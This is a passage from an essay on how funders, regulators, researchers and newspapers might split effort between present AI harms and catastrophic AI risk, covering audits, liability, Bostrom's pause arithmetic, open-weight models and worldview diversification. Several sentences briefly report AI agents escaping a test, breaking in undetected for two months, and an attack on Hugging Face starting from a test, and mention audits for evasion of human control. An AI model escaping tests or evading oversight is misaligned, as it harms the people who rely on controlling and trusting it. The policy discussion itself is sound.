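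The ITN framework can include the campaign, and 80,000 Hours recommends it for political advocacy because past results are a poor guide there. The greater danger is that donors who insist on measurable evidence will leave such work out. GiveWell does fund some of it, though. It paid for the World Health Organization to review its guidelines on two malaria treatments, which GiveWell thinks would otherwise have been delayed by several years.

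For AI risk, institutions may matter more than budget size. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) contrasts the Paris Agreement and the UN's climate panel with the few underfunded institutes and voluntary commitments that deal with AI. He proposes an international panel on AI that would report about every six months. The panel would probably cost very little compared with $1.85 billion, but its value would depend on whether governments and AI companies acted on its reports.

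## Must one choose, and how could a budget be divided?

Some measures reduce both present AI harms and AI risk, so people do not always have to choose between the two. But money, staff and time are limited, and some policies reduce one problem while making the other worse. A large funder can reasonably divide its budget among several causes, but a small donor or a researcher will usually do more good by concentrating on one.

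### Measures that help with both

| Measure | Use against present AI harms | Use against AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding discrimination, privacy breaches and dangerous advice | Testing for dangerous abilities and evasion of human control |
| Incident reporting | Finding patterns that no single victim can see | Learning from near misses |
| Liability | Compensating victims and making carelessness expensive | Discouraging reckless development, up to a point |
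| Interpretability research | Explaining decisions so that people can contest them | Looking for hidden goals or reasoning |
| Limits on use in critical systems | Keeping unreliable AI away from water, power and public services | Giving a hostile AI fewer ways to do damage |

The two kinds of audit need different evidence. An auditor checking whether a hiring system discriminates needs records of its decisions and of the people it rejected. An auditor checking whether a model would evade human control has to test it before release and see how the company uses it internally. But both need access, as well as protection from companies that dislike their findings. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites a call for legal protection for independent evaluators as an example of collaboration between people with different worries about AI.

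One incident-reporting law can easily cover both harm to people, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a benefits system wrongly accusing families of fraud, and loss of control, such as agents escaping from a test without hurting anyone. A rule written for only one of these could miss the other. Even a law that covered both would depend on companies noticing what their systems do, and OpenAI took two months to notice its agents' break-ins.

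*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists insurance and liability among the usual ways societies manage risk. Both work best for harms that somebody can afford to pay for. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. The threat of lawsuits would not give it enough financial reason to spend $20 billion on preventing the disaster, even though that is far less than the expected damage. Penalties for near misses could help, because a company can pay them before a disaster happens.

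Interpretability research studies how AI systems arrive at their outputs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and found that researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain. Ethics researchers have mostly studied explanations of automated decisions, including whether people can act on them. Safety researchers more often want to understand, monitor and control the model itself. Someone refused a loan needs to know what to change, and a description of the model's inner workings may not make that clear.

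The two fields share some methods, so a faulty method can mislead researchers in both. One safety paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might only detect whether the statement contains a negation.

Sætra and Danaher use public services to show how the problems connect. An AI system that helps run these services may already discriminate. If water and electricity supplies come to depend on AI, people could gradually lose control of them, and in the most extreme case a hostile AI could use the water supply to kill. Limits on AI in critical systems would reduce all three dangers, but they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a company's own test.

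Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. Researchers therefore need to test safeguards together, but they rarely do. None of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields dealt with robustness against attacks.

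### Cooperating without agreeing

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from 5% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers they reviewed as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields.

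The split is less hostile than these figures suggest. Among researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as disengaged include those that never mention the other field, and a paper on facial recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's approach outright.

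There is mistrust, though. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people who worry about uncontrollable AI compare working only on algorithmic harms to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Some critics accuse them of hijacking the conversation and helping the companies that cause those harms.

Sætra and Danaher think ordinary risk management could help. They imagine a chemical company that has to prevent spills today and also replace a carbon-intensive business model that cannot last. Competent executives would work on both problems, in proportion to each risk. They could also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now, so agreeing that AI might cause extinction would not commit anyone to a particular budget.

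But the two research communities have no shared board, as a company does, to settle their arguments. They also disagree about how likely each risk is, and they would need to agree on that to compare the risks. Some critics object to comparing the risks at all, because choosing which risks to measure is already a political decision. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, says that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

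A more modest option, which Sætra and Danaher credit to Stix and Maas, is for the two groups to cooperate on a few policies, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. Lawyers call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, because people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. In AI policy, one person might support rules against AI-generated disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a misinformed society would handle a later AI crisis badly.

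Such agreements can break down when circumstances change, since nobody has worked out how far they extend. They can also be too vague to matter. Almost everyone can agree that companies should develop AI responsibly, but this is useful only if they also agree on details such as which tests a model must pass and who may stop its release.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) argues that the two fields are natural allies against the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will delay AI's benefits. Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards safety, agrees with the blogger Scott Alexander that companies do not know how to control their AI systems. Until they do, they cannot reliably prevent either racist outputs or an AI takeover. The philosopher Émile Torres distrusts this alliance because accelerationists and many safety researchers share intellectual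 roots. Torres expects the researchers to join the race to develop AI once they think it is under control. Häggström accepts that the heads of leading laboratories already endorse safety while taking part in that race.

Alliances can also change from one policy to the next. Both fields have reasons to support independent audits, but someone who worries about corporate power may side with accelerationists against restrictions on open models.

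### Would a pause delay cures?

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that worked as intended might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it now raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below a third.

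These thresholds do not show that anyone should accept such a gamble, because people could also wait until AI is safer. When Bostrom includes the option to delay, he finds that the best wait is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

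At the current rate, roughly 62 million people would die during a one-year pause, or about 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths immediately, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people as the delay would kill. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them in its first year, because clinical trials and manufacturing take time, a reduction of 0.076 percentage points would be enough. A pause that covered only the most powerful general systems could also leave much medical research unaffected.

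In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what people want, which includes more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does say that he considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. His calculation is still useful because it shows that even a well-run pause may have victims, but a government cannot learn from it what risks its citizens would accept.

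### Open models and concentrated power

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run or modify it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models help researchers, but their safeguards are easier to remove and developers cannot recall them. They are less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. If a closed model develops a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download an open model with the same ability within about a year.

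*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable acute misuse if open, while others could concentrate a lot of power if closed. Restricting access to a model may protect the public from an engineered disease but make people more dependent on a few companies. It can also make it harder for outsiders to study the model for bias.

Several recent writers reject a choice between these extremes. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, want to take safety seriously while keeping innovation decentralised. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that closed access measurably lowers some risks, because companies can watch for misuse and cut off users, but argues that it should not be the main protection against catastrophe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restrictions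 alone may make AI use harder to observe without proportionately reducing the danger.

Narrow restrictions make the conflict easier to manage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ greatly in their capabilities and risks, so it makes little sense to treat them all alike. A government could require tests before the release of the most capable models and leave the rest alone. It could also give independent researchers access to the models it restricts. Some conflict would remain, because somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust, and developers in other countries might release similar models anyway.

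### Sharing a regulator's staff

The same staff at a regulator cannot investigate a biased benefits system and test a new model for dangerous abilities at the same time. Complaints about present harms have named victims and legal deadlines, so they can easily displace preparation for a catastrophe that may never come. But an alarming new model can also take investigators away from ordinary cases for months.

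Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different departments responsibility for different concerns. For example, a hypothetical regulator with 60 staff might need at least 12 to test a model properly before its release. It could reserve 12 for testing, assign 40 to complaints, and have eight lawyers and data specialists serve both teams. Cutting the testing team to six might save little and leave it unable to do its job. Once testing has its 12, the regulator should put each new recruit wherever that person would prevent more harm.

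Separate departments protect each kind of work but do not determine how large each should be. Charging AI companies for the tests would ease the problem, much as drug companies' fees help pay for reviews of new medicines in the United States. But even a well-funded regulator may struggle to hire experts whom AI companies also want.

### Splitting $100 million

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy spread its giving across worldviews instead of putting all its money into its favourite cause. A "worldview" here is a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving.

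One of his reasons is that returns diminish. He guessed that for causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder can choose among ten worldviews, and a tenth of its budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one achieves 2 × 5, or 10 units, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9, or 14. Spreading loses its advantage if the best worldview is far enough ahead. For example, if a tenth of the budget did 10 units of good under the best one instead of 5, concentrating would achieve 20 units and spreading 19.

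Suppose a foundation has $100 million and finds three worldviews credible. It gives 40% weight to preventing catastrophes, 35% to helping the poorest people in ways it can measure, and 25% to holding companies and governments accountable for the harm their AI does. It divides the money in the same proportions. The last two columns compare the good each share does with the good the whole $100 million would do for the same cause.

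| Use of the money | Amount | Good done, by Karnofsky's rule | Good done, at recent funding levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $40 million | 76% | 41% |
| Malaria nets | $35 million | 35% | 35% |
| Present AI harms | $25 million | 66% | 39% |

Karnofsky's rule implies that a tenth of the money does half the good, so 40% of the money does about 76% of the good. The rule does not apply to malaria nets, because many people still need them and spending $100 million would barely change the value of the next net. The last column instead assumes that each doubling of a field's funding solves the same share of the problem. Its starting figures are $1.85 billion a year for AI risk, $3.9 billion for malaria and a very rough $40 million for present AI harms.

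Diminishing returns were a strong reason to divide $100 million among causes when AI safety was a tiny field. They are now a weak reason, because the last dollar of an extra $100 million spent on AI risk would achieve almost as much as the first. Diminishing returns matter more to Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

### When values conflict

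The other reason to divide a budget is *moral uncertainty*, which means not knowing which moral view is right. Karnofsky illustrates it with campaigns that spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as nets if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, 100 times as much if it counts for a hundredth, and no good if hens don't count. A donor can't settle how much a hen's year counts by doing more research on nets or cages.

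A donor could multiply the value at stake under each worldview by the probability that the worldview is right, but the one with the highest stakes would usually win. A worldview with a 1% chance of being right and 10,000 times the stakes would beat a nearly certain one by about a hundred to one. This brings back the problem of fanaticism. The method also requires a common scale for measuring good under both worldviews.

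Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* rejects that assumption. The funder generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will not do the most good by any single standard. The shares need not be equal. In an earlier update, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to recommend about 10% of its available money for "straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations.

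The weights are a matter of judgement, but a funder that refuses to compare worldviews still makes a trade-off. The foundation in the example could have saved about 15,900 more lives by spending all its money on nets at $4,100 a life. By dividing the money, it has decided that the other work is worth at least as much as saving those lives.

Karnofsky offers another justification. He imagines that people with different values have to agree on how to spend money before they know which of them will be rich. They might all promise that anyone who becomes very rich will support the others' causes too. Under his rule, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have gained, and the others would gain a great deal.

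Teams with different worldviews can also fund projects together. Suppose an audit programme costs $10 million. The foundation's catastrophe team values it as much as $7 million of its usual grants, and the accountability team values it as much as $5 million of its own. Neither would pay for it alone, but if the catastrophe team pays $6 million and the accountability team pays $4 million, both do better than if they had spent the money on their usual grants.

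### Should a small donor split a gift?

A $1,000 donation is too small to noticeably change how much good the next dollar does in any of these fields. If AI safety does three units of good per dollar and malaria nets do one, moving $500 from AI safety to nets loses 1,000 units. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should therefore give everything to the best option, even if it is only probably the best. Investors diversify because a large loss could ruin them, but donors do not face that risk when a gift achieves nothing. Coefficient Giving agrees that it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

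This objection is convincing when the uncertainty is about facts, but weaker when it is about values, because hens and humans are no easier to compare when the budget is small. A donor who sees no common scale for comparing them has as much reason to split $1,000 as a foundation has to split $100 million. Other donors may split a gift to keep a promise or to stay interested in several causes, which are reasonable motives even if they do not maximise expected value.

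If 100,000 small donors each gave $1,000 to the same cause, they would supply the whole $100 million, and the best projects might be unable to use more money. Donors can prevent this without all splitting their gifts if each looks at what others are already funding and gives where the gap is largest.

### Researchers, governments and newspapers

Researchers allocate their skills as well as money. Suppose one researcher can do 10 units of work a year on AI risk or 6 on algorithmic bias, while a colleague can do 4 on AI risk or 5 on bias. The first is better at both, but gives up only 0.6 units of work on bias for each unit on AI risk, while the colleague gives up 1.25. If both problems need work, the first should take AI risk and the colleague should take bias. Because of this *comparative advantage*, the best problem for a particular person to work on may not be the most important one in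 the world.

Some skills are useful for both problems. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025), who specialises in attacks on AI models, places fraud, surveillance, job losses and human extinction on one spectrum, with the later ones requiring more capable AI. Someone who learns how criminals can trick a bank's AI system into approving loans may also learn something about securing a more dangerous system.

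Governments have duties that donors do not. If someone sues because a biased system rejected them for a job, a court cannot refuse to hear them because the judge's time would do more expected good elsewhere. A government must also protect its citizens from disasters that none of them can prevent alone. Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that conflicts over values belong in the democratic process. He recommends dealing with disagreements about how AI will develop by building institutions that can change course as evidence arrives. Such institutions would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

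*Radical Optionality* goes further, arguing that if transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth the cost. That claim is too strong. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, for example, would fail their most cautious test if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Even a policy that passes could use staff and money that would have done more good elsewhere.

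A newspaper's main duty is to give readers an accurate picture of the world as a whole. It can report new evidence about AI risk, including experts' disagreements, and investigate a biased benefits system just as thoroughly. If editors allocated space by expected deaths, AI risk might fill the front page every day, even when nothing had changed, and readers would learn little about an election or a war. If editors covered only harms that had already happened, readers would miss warnings they could still act on. An article about extinction doesn't have to mention every present harm, as long as the newspaper covers those harms too.

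People can work full-time on AI risk without claiming that everyone else should. Nuclear safety inspectors spend all their time on reactors, and that doesn't mean the country should close hospitals to hire more inspectors. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 staff in 2025. With a hundred times as many, they would still employ about one in 30,000 of the world's workers.
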